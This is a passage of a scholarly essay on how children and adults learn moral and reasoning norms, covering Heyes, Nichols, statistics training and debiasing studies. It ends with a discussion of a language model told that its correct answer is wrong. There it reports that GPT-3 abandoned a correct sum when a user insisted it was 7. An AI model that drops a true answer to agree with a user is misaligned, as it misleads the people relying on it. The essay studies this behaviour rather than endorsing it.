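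Dwyer could reply that this teaches children only about things they or their friends have done, and that no child has learned from experience that axe murder is wrong. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to hurt people, and that this rule easily extends to axes. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing adult norms where there is no such simple rule, as with sex or social rank. If they were good at it, that would be a real example of children knowing more than their evidence supports, but he knows of none.

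A weakness in his reply is that the distinction appears between the ages of two and three, but the parents in the study he cites had three-year-olds. He has to assume that they already disciplined their children in both ways when the children were younger. He supports this with a small sample of four children aged about one and a half at a party, whose parents got angry when they hurt each other but never when they broke rules of etiquette.

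Cases of children who grow up without moral training would be more informative, but nobody can ethically create them. Prinz discusses Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, once deliberately punished him for doing his lessons well. Victor, who normally submitted to punishment, fought back and bit him, and Itard took this as proof that the boy had a feeling for justice. The episode is weak evidence that a moral sense can develop without a moral education, because Itard had by then long been punishing Victor for stealing. Itard was also keen to take credit for the result, and Prinz points out that even a rat may react violently when punishment suddenly replaces a reward it expects.

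Prinz counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to it. A starling can learn the songs of many other birds, using an inherited system for learning songs. Pigeons can learn to play toy pianos, using the general-purpose system that lets them learn almost anything that brings food. Everyone agrees that children learn the norms of their community. The dispute is over whether they use a dedicated system, as starlings do for songs, or a general-purpose one, as pigeons do for the piano.

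### A way of thinking learned from other people

The psychologist Heyes (2023) proposes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that children begin with general-purpose processes they share with many other animals, and that adults and other children then teach them a specialised way of thinking about norms. She calls this way of thinking a cognitive gadget, as opposed to a cognitive instinct.

The early processes are mostly unconscious. A toddler learns to give toys to people because giving gets her hugs, just as she learns that reaching gets her toys. With enough repetition, the behaviour may become a habit, like the lever pressing of the overtrained rats. Heyes suggests that Victorian children who had learned to stand when an adult came in would have found it hard to stop. The feeling of standing up could also become pleasant, because it had so often come just before smiles and attention. A child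 would then obey the norm for its own sake, without needing an inherited mechanism.

Enforcement can have an equally simple explanation. People and other animals generally like what is familiar and tend to find unexpected events unpleasant. When the puppet does something unexpected, the child feels bad and is unfriendly to it. She has also learned that saying words like "No!" and "must" gets people to change what they are doing. On this explanation, she doesn't have to think that the puppet has broken a rule.

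Children start to think explicitly about norms later, when they realise that other people expect certain behaviour and react as they do because of these expectations. They learn this largely from what Heyes calls commentary, the constant remarks people make about what others should and shouldn't do. With the help of this commentary and their growing ability to reason and understand other minds, they gradually learn to think in terms of rules. Thinking this way also changes what they feel. A child who feels vaguely bad after refusing to share learns to understand the feeling as guilt, and her behaviour then depends less on whether anyone is there to punish her.

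Heyes thinks that explicit thinking about norms is specialised in the same sense as reading. Literate adults have mental processes dedicated to written words, and after enough practice they cannot help reading a word they see. But writing is far too recent for evolution to have built these processes, so each reader must have acquired them. This is acquired specialisation, like the chess player's, except that nearly everyone in a literate society has it.

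Reading also illustrates a distinction Heyes draws in *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2019), between learning about other people and learning from them. A child can learn to recognise faces by looking at people who can't recognise anyone themselves. But she can't learn to read aloud by listening to illiterate people, because the sounds they make won't match the words on the page. She has to learn from people who already have the skill. They don't have to be trying to teach her, and adults often "leak" their norms through a frown or an angry remark. Only learning from others passes a way of thinking down the generations and so allows better versions of it to spread, a process Heyes calls cultural evolution.

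Her evidence that children learn explicit norm thinking from others comes mainly from differences between people. Children help people they have seen helping others from age three in China and age five in Germany. English-speaking children use words like "must" and "should" more if their parents do. Among people aged 5 to 86, scores on a standard test of moral reasoning rise steadily with years of education. These findings suggest that experience matters, but each has other explanations. For example, children may talk like their parents partly because they share genes, and people who reason well may stay in school longer.

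Heyes's case against Sripada and Stich is stronger when she points out that children confuse what is common with what is required. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and explained that this was "not allowed". Adults do something similar. In one experiment, they learned about an invented hunting tool called a stagnar, and their idea of a normal stagnar blended the average length with the ideal length. Heyes argues that a mechanism dedicated to what people require should not be so easily affected by what is merely common.

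This is a problem for a mechanism that takes in only signs of approval and disapproval, but less so for the more open kind of specialised mechanism that Carruthers defends. What most people do is usually a good clue to what they require, so a norm system that didn't use it would miss many norms.

Heyes also questions how strongly people want to punish. In laboratory economic games, the experimenter is always watching. In more natural settings, people in Western societies seldom make a sacrifice to punish someone who has harmed a third party if nobody is watching. She accepts that people enjoy punishing violators, but rats, mice and hamsters also seem to enjoy fighting, since they will work for the chance to fight another of their species.

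### Objections to the gadget

Heyes answered commentaries on her article in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022). One commentator, Kim Sterelny, questioned whether the gadget exists, since people may think about norms in the same way they think about any other subject, such as trains. Heyes concedes that he may be right. Her main reason for expecting a distinctive way of thinking is Cheng and Holyoak's work on permission schemas, which rests mostly on how Western adults perform in the card task. She describes the rest of her case as a hunch based on the gadget's resemblance to reading.

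If Sterelny is right, people need no specialised machinery for norms, inherited or acquired. They would rely on general learning, general reasoning and a great deal of knowledge about what others expect. Samuels raised a similar possibility about detecting cheats, but there the knowledge would come from evolution instead of from other people.

Heyes wants psychologists to explain three kinds of behaviour (compliance, enforcement and commentary) without assuming that people have rules in their heads. Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews objected to this way of defining the subject, because there seems to be nothing to comply with or enforce except a rule. Heyes replies that compliance is whatever part of a person's behaviour other people's reactions maintain. Some animals may also meet this definition. If vervet monkeys took up the local diet because the rest of the troop rewarded them for it,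 she would count this as normative behaviour. The definition is useful for comparing species, but we can't use it to identify commitment, because the dog that leaves the sausages alone would meet it too.

Schmidt, Amrisha Vaish and Rakoczy defended a third position. They think that people inherit a rich capacity for sharing goals and intentions, which other animals lack, but not a mechanism for norms. A child who has joined in a game sees it as something "we" do, so she minds when the puppet does it differently. They added that many of their experiments do control for how regular and familiar the actions are. Heyes agrees about the controls, but complains that researchers in this tradition usually predict a result from their own theory, obtain it and count it as confirmation, without checking whether a rival theory predicts something else.

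The experiment with 18-month-olds seems to be at least a partial exception. Some infants had learned the action as a shared one, and others as one person's preference. Both groups had seen it, so familiarity alone does not explain why the first group corrected the puppet more. But the adult who presented the action as something "we" do may also have been more fun to play with. The first group would then have had more reward to lose when the puppet spoiled the game, which is the kind of explanation Heyes prefers.

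Jonathan Birch thought Heyes had left out the feeling of being under an obligation. Heyes says that when she imagines such cases she finds only a general feeling of conflict, like the one she has when she can't decide whether to change queues in a supermarket. She also doubts that anyone could measure a feeling of obligation in infants. Her doubt is a fair point about method, but the feeling may still matter to the question of commitment. Ginsborg held that following a rule requires a sense that one's action is appropriate, and a child who only found the puppet's move unpleasant would lack that sense.

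An older objection to gadgets in general is that they would have turned into instincts. If thinking about norms has helped people survive for thousands of generations, natural selection should have favoured children who needed less teaching to do it. Heyes answers with research on fear. On her reading of the evidence, people learn to fear snakes especially easily only because evolution made snakes better at attracting attention. The fear itself is learned through the same process as a fear of flowers, not a specialised one. She thinks evolution similarly made children more interested in faces, voices and approval, which helps them learn about everything from other people.

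### Inferring a rule from a few violations

A child can learn from rewards and frowns whether she has done something wrong, but not how far the rule extends. In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children can work this out by ordinary statistical inference. One principle he uses concerns the size of a rule, which is the number of different kinds of act it forbids.

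Suppose a child knows that there is a rule about toys but not what it is. The rule might forbid only throwing them, which covers 5 kinds of act, such as throwing bricks and throwing dolls. Or it might forbid all rough play with them, which covers 20 kinds of act, including those 5. She learns of three violations, all of them throwing. Both rules forbid throwing, but if the wider rule were in force, it would be a strange coincidence that none of the three violations was banging or kicking.

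If each example comes at random from the acts that a rule forbids, the probability of any particular example is 1 divided by the size of the rule. For three examples:

narrow rule: (1/5)³ = 1/125

wide rule: (1/20)³ = 1/8000

The examples are therefore 8000/125 = 64 times as likely under the narrow rule. The ratio is 4 cubed because the wide rule is four times as large and there are three examples. If the child first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 98 per cent sure of the narrow one. If she first thought the wide rule ten times as likely, the odds in favour of the narrow rule would be only 6.4 to 1. A single example of banging would rule out the narrow rule.

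The calculation is not specific to norms. Someone who hears the word "fep" applied to three Dalmatians can use it to guess that the word means Dalmatian and not dog. Nichols and his colleagues use such reasoning to explain why people tend to take rules as forbidding acts rather than outcomes. A rule against leaving toys on the floor is narrower than one that also forbids walking past toys left by somebody else. If every example a child meets is of someone leaving toys, she should infer the narrower rule. Children could learn the distinction between doing harm and allowing it in the same way, though philosophers have sometimes taken that distinction as a sign of innate moral principles.

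The calculation assumes that the child already considers both rules possible and has some idea of how likely each is. It also assumes that the examples are independent, that each is really a violation, and that every kind of act is equally likely to turn up and may turn up more than once.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the examples are drawn from the set of things the rule forbids. This is roughly true when an adult thinks of three forbidden things and tells the child about them, but not when a parent scolds a child for whatever she happens to do. If the child likes throwing things and throws three toys, both rules predict three scoldings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 64. She can then learn how far the rule extends only by trying something else. The size principle may therefore work better for a child who hears a lot of commentary than for one who mainly gets scolded.

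The principle doesn't help with Kripke's problem either. Addition and quaddition each give exactly one answer to every sum, so they make the child's examples equally likely. She needs some other reason to think quaddition improbable from the start. Nichols also assumes that people inherit a good deal, including the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause, but he claims that they need no inherited concepts that are specifically moral.

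### Railton on learning what matters

Nichols explains how a child could learn the rules of her community, whatever they are. In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Railton (2016) thinks that general learning can also help her go beyond those rules and criticise them. He describes a moral point of view as impartial, general, consistent and independent of special authority. It guides thought and action and gives weight to whether people are better or worse off. The question is how a learner that started with its own rewards could come to think this way.

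Railton's answer is that people learn about one another in much the same way that a rat learns a maze. A rat that explores a maze forms a representation of its layout that does not depend on where the rat is standing. When it rests, its brain activity retraces the routes, including in directions it never took, and begins to construct short cuts. He thinks a child learns what is good or bad for herself but can also simulate how things go for others. She gradually forms a picture, independent of her own position, of who is helpful and which actions hurt. She may then disapprove of something that everyone around her accepts.

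Railton also has a general reply to the poverty of the stimulus argument. Before an infant could use an innate language module, she would have to pick out speech from other noise, divide it into words despite differences between voices, and recognise what people were talking about. Children learn to do all this in the same early years, also without much instruction. If general learning can handle these tasks, it is less obvious why the language module is needed. A defender of modules could propose additional ones for these tasks, but Railton suspects that this only postpones the problem.

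Infants' supposed preference for helpful characters is weak evidence for either his view or an innate moral sense. In a 2007 experiment, babies of six to ten months watched a red circle with googly eyes trying to climb a slope. A yellow triangle accompanied it to the top, or a blue square accompanied it back to the bottom. The babies later reached more often for the triangle. But Heyes recounts that it took five years for anyone to point out that the circle bounced attractively at the top and was in an unpleasant-looking collision at the bottom. Babies could have associated the triangle with the bouncing. Researchers in other laboratories have found the preference in only 37 per cent of their experiments.

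Even if Railton is right about how people acquire their moral intuitions, those intuitions may not deserve trust. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers who appeal to an intuition still have to give reasons for trusting it, however sophisticated the learning behind it. One problem is that learning can only be as good as the experience it draws on. A child who grows up in a segregated town may learn with great accuracy which people her neighbours respect, and come to feel that the others matter less. Her simulations of how the others feel will be poor, because she never meets them. Railton can reply that more experience would correct her, and sometimes it does, but she would first have to notice that something was missing.

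### Which findings separate the theories

Much of the evidence each side cites fits every theory. Societies everywhere could have norms because people inherit a norm system, or because they all face similar problems and solve them with the same general abilities. The tendency to obey norms for their own sake could be inherited or could result from years of praise. Differences between cultures don't settle the question either, since an inherited mechanism for acquiring norms would also pick up different norms in China and Germany, perhaps at different speeds. Brain scans show that agreeing with other people activates the same reward system as food or money, but a specialised norm system could easily use that reward system too.

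The most informative experiments would change what children have learned before they meet the puppet. Heyes suggests making the puppet's "wrong" action as familiar as the right one, or rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If protest comes from familiarity and reward, the first change should make it fade, and the second should reverse it, so that children object when the puppet copies the adult correctly. If children have inferred a rule, neither change should affect their protest much.

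The experiment with two locations already goes some way towards this, because the children objected to an action they knew well. But it is not conclusive, because Heyes's early processes track what usually happens in similar circumstances, and the children had seen the objects used differently at the game's location. She has more difficulty explaining why children infer rules from single actions. In the 2011 experiment, three-year-olds saw the same kind of action whether the adult performed it confidently or seemed to invent it, but they inferred a rule mainly when the adult was confident. Perhaps, as she suggests, copying confident adults has benefited them in the past. If so, children who have learned in the laboratory that it is better to copy hesitant adults should start to enforce what hesitant adults do.

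A reversal of this kind would be strong evidence against an inherited norm system that relies on fixed cues to identify norms. It would count less against Nichols's account, because a rational learner should also change its mind about whom to learn from.

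## Adults taught statistics and logic

Most of the rules in the puppet experiments are conventions that a group could change by agreement. Small samples are unreliable whatever people agree, and many people learn how unreliable only as adults, from a teacher. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists doubted that such lessons changed how anyone thought outside the classroom. Edward Thorndike, for example, had found that practice at crossing out letters did little to improve people's ability to cross out parts of speech. Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987), in *Teaching reasoning*, argued that this pessimism had gone too far, and that even brief training in some general rules could help people with everyday problems.

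### Training in the law of large numbers

The law of large numbers implies that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it comes from. If a proportion p of the gumballs in an urn are blue, the typical error of a random sample of n gumballs is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 70 per cent blue gumballs, this comes to about 46 percentage points for a single gumball, 23 for four and 9 for twenty-five.

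In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught this law to adults and high school students using such an urn. The 347 participants then wrote answers to everyday problems. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. An answer counted as statistical if it used an idea such as chance or sample size, and as good if it used the idea correctly.

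Without training, 42 per cent of answers were statistical. The figure was 56 per cent for people who had learned the rule from a short text and the urn demonstration, 54 per cent for people who had read three worked examples, and 64 per cent for people who had done both, which took about 25 minutes. People who read only a one-sentence statement of the law scored 44 per cent, so a reminder was not enough. The proportion of statistical answers that were good also rose, from 54 per cent in the untrained group to 71 per cent after the full training.

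The worked examples all concerned measurable things, such as sporting results, but they helped just as much with lotteries and with personal matters, such as which college a student would like. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples and again found that training helped no more with the subject people had studied than with others. The training did not make people criticise sample size indiscriminately. On three problems where that criticism was out of place, trained participants made it about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for untrained participants.

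These tests came straight after the lesson. Fong and Nisbett later tested some students two weeks after training. In *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), they report that the training still helped with subjects it had not covered, but by then it helped more with the subject it had covered.

The most informative experiment about commitment hid its connection with teaching from the participants. Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course and asked them to take part in a survey about sport. They called half in the first week of term and half in the last. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that a player who wins the award has probably had an unusually good year, and his next will probably be closer to his average. At the start of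 term, 16 per cent gave a statistical answer, compared with 37 per cent at the end. On a question about early-season batting averages, the figure rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The researchers found no effect on two other questions and could not explain why.

None of the men suspected a connection with the course, so they were not trying to please a teacher. But the study had no comparison group of students taking a different course, and even at the end of term most of the men explained the rookie's decline without statistics.

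### Why a course in logic did less

Instruction in abstract logic has a poorer record. Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tested it in 1986 with the four-card task, in which people must look for a case of P without Q. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) reports that neither an intensive session on conditional rules nor a whole course in logic improved people's choices. Brief instruction about obligations did, especially when people could interpret the rule in the problem as one.

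Nisbett's group explains this with learned schemas, such as the one for permission. *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985) proposed these schemas as an alternative to formal logic. They can be very abstract. About 60 per cent of people solved a version of the card task about taking "action A" only after satisfying "precondition P", with no story, while 20 per cent solved the original. On this view, teaching works when it sharpens a rule that people already have in a rough form. Everyone has some experience of judging from too few cases, but few people have ever needed the logician's "if". Fong and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, because they deliberately left out problems that almost nobody solves statistically without training.

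The way teachers present logic may also contribute to the failure. Explaining when sentences containing "if" and "or" are true has helped students more than demonstrating formal derivations. Knowing examples also seems to help. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that adults who knew more examples reasoned better about conditionals in algebra, even after the researchers allowed for their general knowledge of algebra. Training that gave people more examples improved their reasoning. A person who can't think of a case of P without Q will find it hard to notice that "if P, then Q" is false.

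Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. Psychology and medical students improved markedly at statistical and methodological problems, including everyday ones, but law students did not. All three groups improved at conditional problems, although their courses did not centre on formal logic. The researchers think these fields teach people to check causes, permissions and obligations. Chemistry students improved at neither kind of problem, but only 18 of them took the second test.

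### Games that reduce bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes a later programme aimed at particular errors, in which people either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. One video and its matching game taught people about confirmation bias (testing and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks), the tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances, and the "bias blind spot" (seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers). Another video and game covered three different biases. The games also made players commit the errors, gave them feedback on how biased they had been and let them practise.

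In the experiment on confirmation bias and the blind spot, 243 people completed the training and 196 returned for a test eight weeks later. Bias scores fell by 46 per cent immediately after the game and were still 35 per cent down at the later test. With the video, they fell by 19 per cent at first and were 20 per cent down at the later test. In the second experiment, the later test came after twelve weeks, and both methods still had an effect. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before, but this would not explain why the game usually did better than the video.

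Someone can learn to describe a norm well without becoming much better at following it. Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases than the players were, averaging 69 out of 100 compared with 59, but the players committed the biases less.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested the same game with business students who did not know that anyone was measuring their bias. In an ordinary class, the students had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure, a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed seemed inconclusive. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine would almost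 certainly fail in that day's cold.

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the 108 who had not. The students had picked their own training dates, so the better reasoners might have signed up early. The trained group did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this, and when they compared only students who had trained within a day or so of the class, before or after. The result is encouraging, though most of the trained students still chose to race.

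There is little other evidence of this kind. In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet found only 12 adequate studies that had followed people for at least two weeks after debiasing training, and only one that had tested whether the training carried over to a different setting. They concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

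### Being able to reason well and caring about it

Everything so far concerns what people can do or tend to do. A student might use the law of large numbers just because it happens to come to mind, and feel no discomfort at having ignored it the day before. Another might care a great deal about believing things on good evidence but never have learned how samples can be misleading.

In *Moralized Rationality* (2016), the psychologist Tomas Ståhl and his colleagues Maarten Zaal and Linda Skitka tried to measure caring about rationality separately, using two questionnaires. One measures how far people agree that relying on logic and evidence is a moral virtue and failing to do so a moral fault. The other measures how important being rational is to them personally. People's answers to the two were related but distinct, and their scores on the moral questionnaire stayed stable when they retook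 it later. High scorers on the moral questionnaire were more inclined to want people punished for forming beliefs irrationally. They were also more willing to support a charity that opposes the spread of irrational beliefs, even after the researchers allowed for how important rationality was to them personally.

The personal questionnaire may be a better measure of commitment than the moral one. People can want to punish others' irrationality without ever examining their own beliefs, as the card task and the children's protests suggested. They can also see a contradiction in their beliefs as their own mistake, and correct it, without thinking they have done anything immoral. Both questionnaires rely on self-report, which is a weak test of whether people correct their errors.

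In *Epistemic Rationality* (2018), Ståhl and Jan-Willem van Prooijen report that people who tended to think analytically were less likely to believe in the paranormal, but only if they also placed a high value on having rational grounds for their beliefs. They found this in two samples, but found a similar pattern for conspiracy theories in only one. Because these are correlations, they do not show that getting people to value rational grounds more would make them more sceptical. They suggest why a course that only teaches a skill may leave many beliefs unchanged.

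### A mechanism for exchanging reasons

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give an evolutionary explanation of why people feel bound by standards of reasoning, even if those standards are hard to learn and easy to neglect. They think people have a specialised mechanism for producing and judging reasons, which works on any topic but deals only with how reasons support conclusions.

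They argue that its function is social. People benefit from persuading others and justifying what they have done, while listeners benefit from learning true things without being misled, so they need to check what they hear. A speaker can get away with being lazy and one-sided because the listener will object if the reasons are poor, but a careless listener risks being misled. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased when they produce reasons and much more demanding when they judge other people's.

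Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they judged what they thought were other people's explanations, one of which was secretly their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often when their answer had been wrong.

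Discussion helps for the same reason. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone solved the four-card task, compared with 75 per cent of groups. Copying a clever member does not fully explain this, since some groups found the answer although none of their members had chosen it beforehand. Between them, the students evidently already had most of what the logic course had failed to provide, but they needed someone to object to their answers before they could use it.

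This is an account of how reasons bind people. Anyone who offers a reason invites others to hold her to it, and she loses credibility if she later ignores it. But the participants who rejected their own arguments thought they were judging a stranger's, and they applied a standard they had not applied to themselves. Commitment would require them to apply it to their own arguments too, and on Mercier and Sperber's account people do this reluctantly, usually because others insist.

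### Rationality as a learned pattern

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities give nearly the opposite account of the machinery. They start from an adult who already has a culture and suppose that her brain contains a network that works like a language model. They leave open how much of this network's structure is innate.

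Suppose she has had a superb meal and a friend asks whether the restaurant is always that good. Her situation, her role and her memories form a context, and she continues the pattern as a language model continues a half-finished text. In effect, she answers the question of what someone like her does in a situation like this. If she has come to see herself as a statistician, she may say that one visit is not much to go on, but at a birthday dinner for the chef she may just say that it is wonderful.

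Other people then react, with anything from a raised eyebrow to a prison sentence. She and everyone else draw on those reactions the next time. Patterns that people maintain in this way are norms. They include epistemic norms, which are a community's standards for reasoning and justification. On this theory, being rational means keeping to those standards.

The main rival is rational-choice theory, which holds that people identify their options, estimate the consequences of each and choose the one with the highest expected value. To predict anything with this theory, one must first assume what people value. Leibo and colleagues claim to explain the same behaviour without assuming a basic reward or a fixed set of preferences, because on their account tastes also come from the patterns. People also learn to compare options by expected value, and do so where others expect it. The researchers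 accept that incentives work but deny that a theory needs to treat them separately. They consider their account simpler, but this is hard to judge because the account assumes a mind that has already absorbed a whole culture.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones. People can state an explicit norm exactly, like a law or the formula for sampling error, and they follow it by keeping it in mind and reasoning deliberately. They follow an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to put it into words. Leibo and colleagues connect explicit norms with the hippocampus, which supports memory for particular facts and events, and implicit norms with slower changes in the cortex. Most of the norms people follow are implicit, which is why they usually behave appropriately without thinking, but they can still override a habit by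 attending to an explicit rule.

The training studies fit this distinction fairly well. Just after the lesson with the gumballs, people had the rule in mind and could apply it to any subject. Two weeks later, their use of it had begun to depend on the subject. Fong and colleagues asked people why a second visit to an excellent restaurant so often disappoints. About 5 per cent of students with no training in statistics gave a statistical answer, compared with 80 per cent of a group made up mostly of scientists with doctorates. Thinking statistically may have become automatic for the scientists. But they also differed from the students in ability and much else, and an ordinary theory of memory and practice would predict the same results.

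The two theories differ more over culture. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people everywhere should judge others' reasons more strictly than their own and gain from arguing. In 2016, Mercier and three colleagues reported that discussion also improved reasoning in a Maya community in Guatemala. Leibo and colleagues could reply that every society may have developed some practice of giving reasons, which would also be compatible with Heyes's account of norms as something children learn from others. The theory of Leibo and colleagues more distinctively predicts that standards of reasoning will vary, as they do between academic fields. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, an AFT column for American teachers, notes that literary criticism and mathematics have different norms for good evidence and valid argument. It adds that some inferences are mistakes everywhere, such as inferring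 P from "if P then Q" and Q.

### Whether a local standard can be the right one

If being rational means following the standards of one's community, then in a community that trusted a sample of four gumballs over a sample of twenty-five, it would be rational to do the same. Nobody could say that its members were all reasoning badly, because whatever everyone did would be correct. This is the same problem as with Smith, who never carries, but on a larger scale.

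People asked the training researchers how they knew that their preferred answers were right. Lehman and colleagues replied that the right answer is the one that experts agree on. Taken alone, this would mean that the law of large numbers is true because experts agree on it. But they also pointed out that people who give the preferred answers tend to give matching answers to uncontroversial questions about devices such as dice, where a wrong answer can lose money whatever the experts think.

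The best reply to the worry builds on this by separating why people follow a standard from whether the standard is good. Leibo and colleagues themselves describe epistemic norms as technologies that evolve within a culture. A bridge is also the product of a particular culture, but whether it stands up doesn't depend on whether people approve of it. Similarly, the typical error of a sample of four is 23 percentage points in every society, and a community that relied on such samples could discover its mistake by emptying the urn and counting the contents.

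This reply gives up the claim that rationality consists in following the prevailing standards, and keeps only the account of how people learn and enforce them. It also assumes that the community wants to know what is in the urn. Papineau would accept that, since he thinks nothing about truth itself obliges people to seek it. Where no check like emptying the urn is available, as when historians disagree about whether a narrative or a statistical model explains a war better, it may be impossible to show that one standard is better without relying on that standard.

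A person can still be committed to a standard that she learned from her culture. What she is committed to becomes clearer when the people around her start to accept something worse. If she only wants their approval, she will change with them, but if she wants to get things right, she has a reason to object. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), for example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that research psychologists, who had all studied statistics, put far too much trust in small samples when planning and judging experiments. Tversky and Kahneman criticised their own profession's habits using the statistics that it taught its students.

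## A language model told that its correct answer is wrong

Tversky and Kahneman kept to the standards of statistics when other psychologists had become lax about them. A user can put a language model in a similar position, on a small scale, by telling it that its correct answer is wrong. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the model's response can show whether it is committed to a norm, and that at least one model has already shown such commitment.

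Fleig-Goldstein's example is the sum 3 + 3. When the user said the answer was 7, GPT-3 gave up its correct answer and GPT-4 did not. The GPT-3 story comes from a talk the philosopher Colin Allen gave in February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month, so the talk is probably not the source for what GPT-4 did, and Fleig-Goldstein cites no other source. This is an anecdote about two old models, with no record of how often either one gave up a correct answer.

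He argues that GPT-4 showed a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms when it resisted a false correction. Engineers train language models by general-purpose methods, which usually include rewarding the answers that people prefer. Nobody built a faculty for norms into GPT-4, and it didn't inherit one through evolution. He concludes that general-purpose learning can produce such a commitment without an evolved, specialised faculty. It doesn't surprise him that training a model to please people could do this, because people don't find constant agreement very pleasing.

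### Doing one's best under constraints

GPT-4's firmness counts as a commitment only if it is more than a habit of printing 6. Fleig-Goldstein explains the difference using resource-rationality, an idea from cognitive science. He treats a strategy as rational in the ordinary sense if it best achieves a given goal in a given environment. A resource-rational strategy is the best one available to a system given its constraints, which are the facts about the system that impede its performance.

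Suppose someone has five seconds to multiply 48 by 52 in her head. Her best strategy may be to round both numbers to 50 and answer 2500. If she gets a pencil and another minute, she can work out the exact answer, 2496, so rounding is no longer her best strategy. If she still rounds, she isn't being resource-rational, even though her method hasn't changed.

A constraint can be any material fact about a system, such as hunger in an animal, the number of layers in a network, or the text a language model is working from. When a user types "No, it's 7", she adds a misleading sentence to that text, which makes the right answer harder for the model to give.

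Any behaviour is the best available to a system with enough constraints, so calling a system resource-rational is no great compliment. Fleig-Goldstein does rule out the cheapest way of making the description fit, which would be to list "makes this mistake" as a constraint. Researchers have to find the material fact that causes the mistake. What interests him more is what happens when the constraints change, and he defines two capacities:

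Unbounded meta-reflective capacity: whichever of its constraints someone changes, the system remains resource-rational.

Bounded meta-reflective capacity: the system remains resource-rational when someone changes some of its constraints, though not necessarily others.

Constraints can loosen as well as tighten. A rule of thumb for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that looks five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead. A program that gained this ability but kept the old rule would fail the test.

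Fleig-Goldstein claims that a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to it. A system with this capacity persists when the goal gets harder to reach and improves when the goal gets easier, and he thinks this is what having a commitment involves. A system that gives up at the first difficulty has at most "a flimsy aspiration". He is saying when a commitment is present, not defining "commitment", so he can agree with Bilgrami that commitments are not dispositions and still use behaviour to detect them.

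Steady performance counts as meta-reflection only if the system had to do something different to maintain it. A student who does as well in 45 minutes as she used to do in an hour has adapted to a new difficulty, whereas printing the test on blue paper would not require her to adapt. Researchers can look for signs of extra effort, such as taking longer to answer, or check whether similar systems fail under the same conditions. GPT-3's failure is some evidence that the user's message made the task harder, but nothing in the anecdote shows that GPT-4 did anything to compensate. Fleig-Goldstein describes GPT-4 as shifting away from a general strategy of deference and giving priority to truth. It may have done so, or 6 may be so likely to follow "3 + 3 =" that one contrary sentence made no difference.

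### Which of two systems is more committed

Commitments come in degrees on this view. Fleig-Goldstein counts one system's commitment as stronger than another's if the second system fails under every condition where the first fails, and under at least one more.

Imagine three models that all give correct sums in ordinary conditions. Researchers then try four difficulties: a user who flatly denies the answer, a user who claims to be a mathematician, ten-digit numbers, and a very long conversation. The models fail as follows:

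Model A: claimed mathematician

Model B: claimed mathematician, long conversation

Model C: ten-digit numbers

A is more committed than B, because B fails wherever A does and also in long conversations. We cannot rank A and C, because each holds up under a condition where the other fails. We cannot rank B and C either, even though B fails under two conditions and C under only one. To rank them by counting, we would have to know how to weigh failures in long conversations against failures on ten-digit sums, and Fleig-Goldstein thinks there is no general way to do this. As an example, he asks whether someone who eats meat only when a restaurant serves nothing else is a more committed vegan than someone who eats it only to avoid social awkwardness.

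A ranking also depends on how finely researchers divide the conditions. If they replaced "claimed mathematician" with "claimed professor" and "claimed student", they might find that A gives way to both and B only to the professor. Then they could not rank A and B either.

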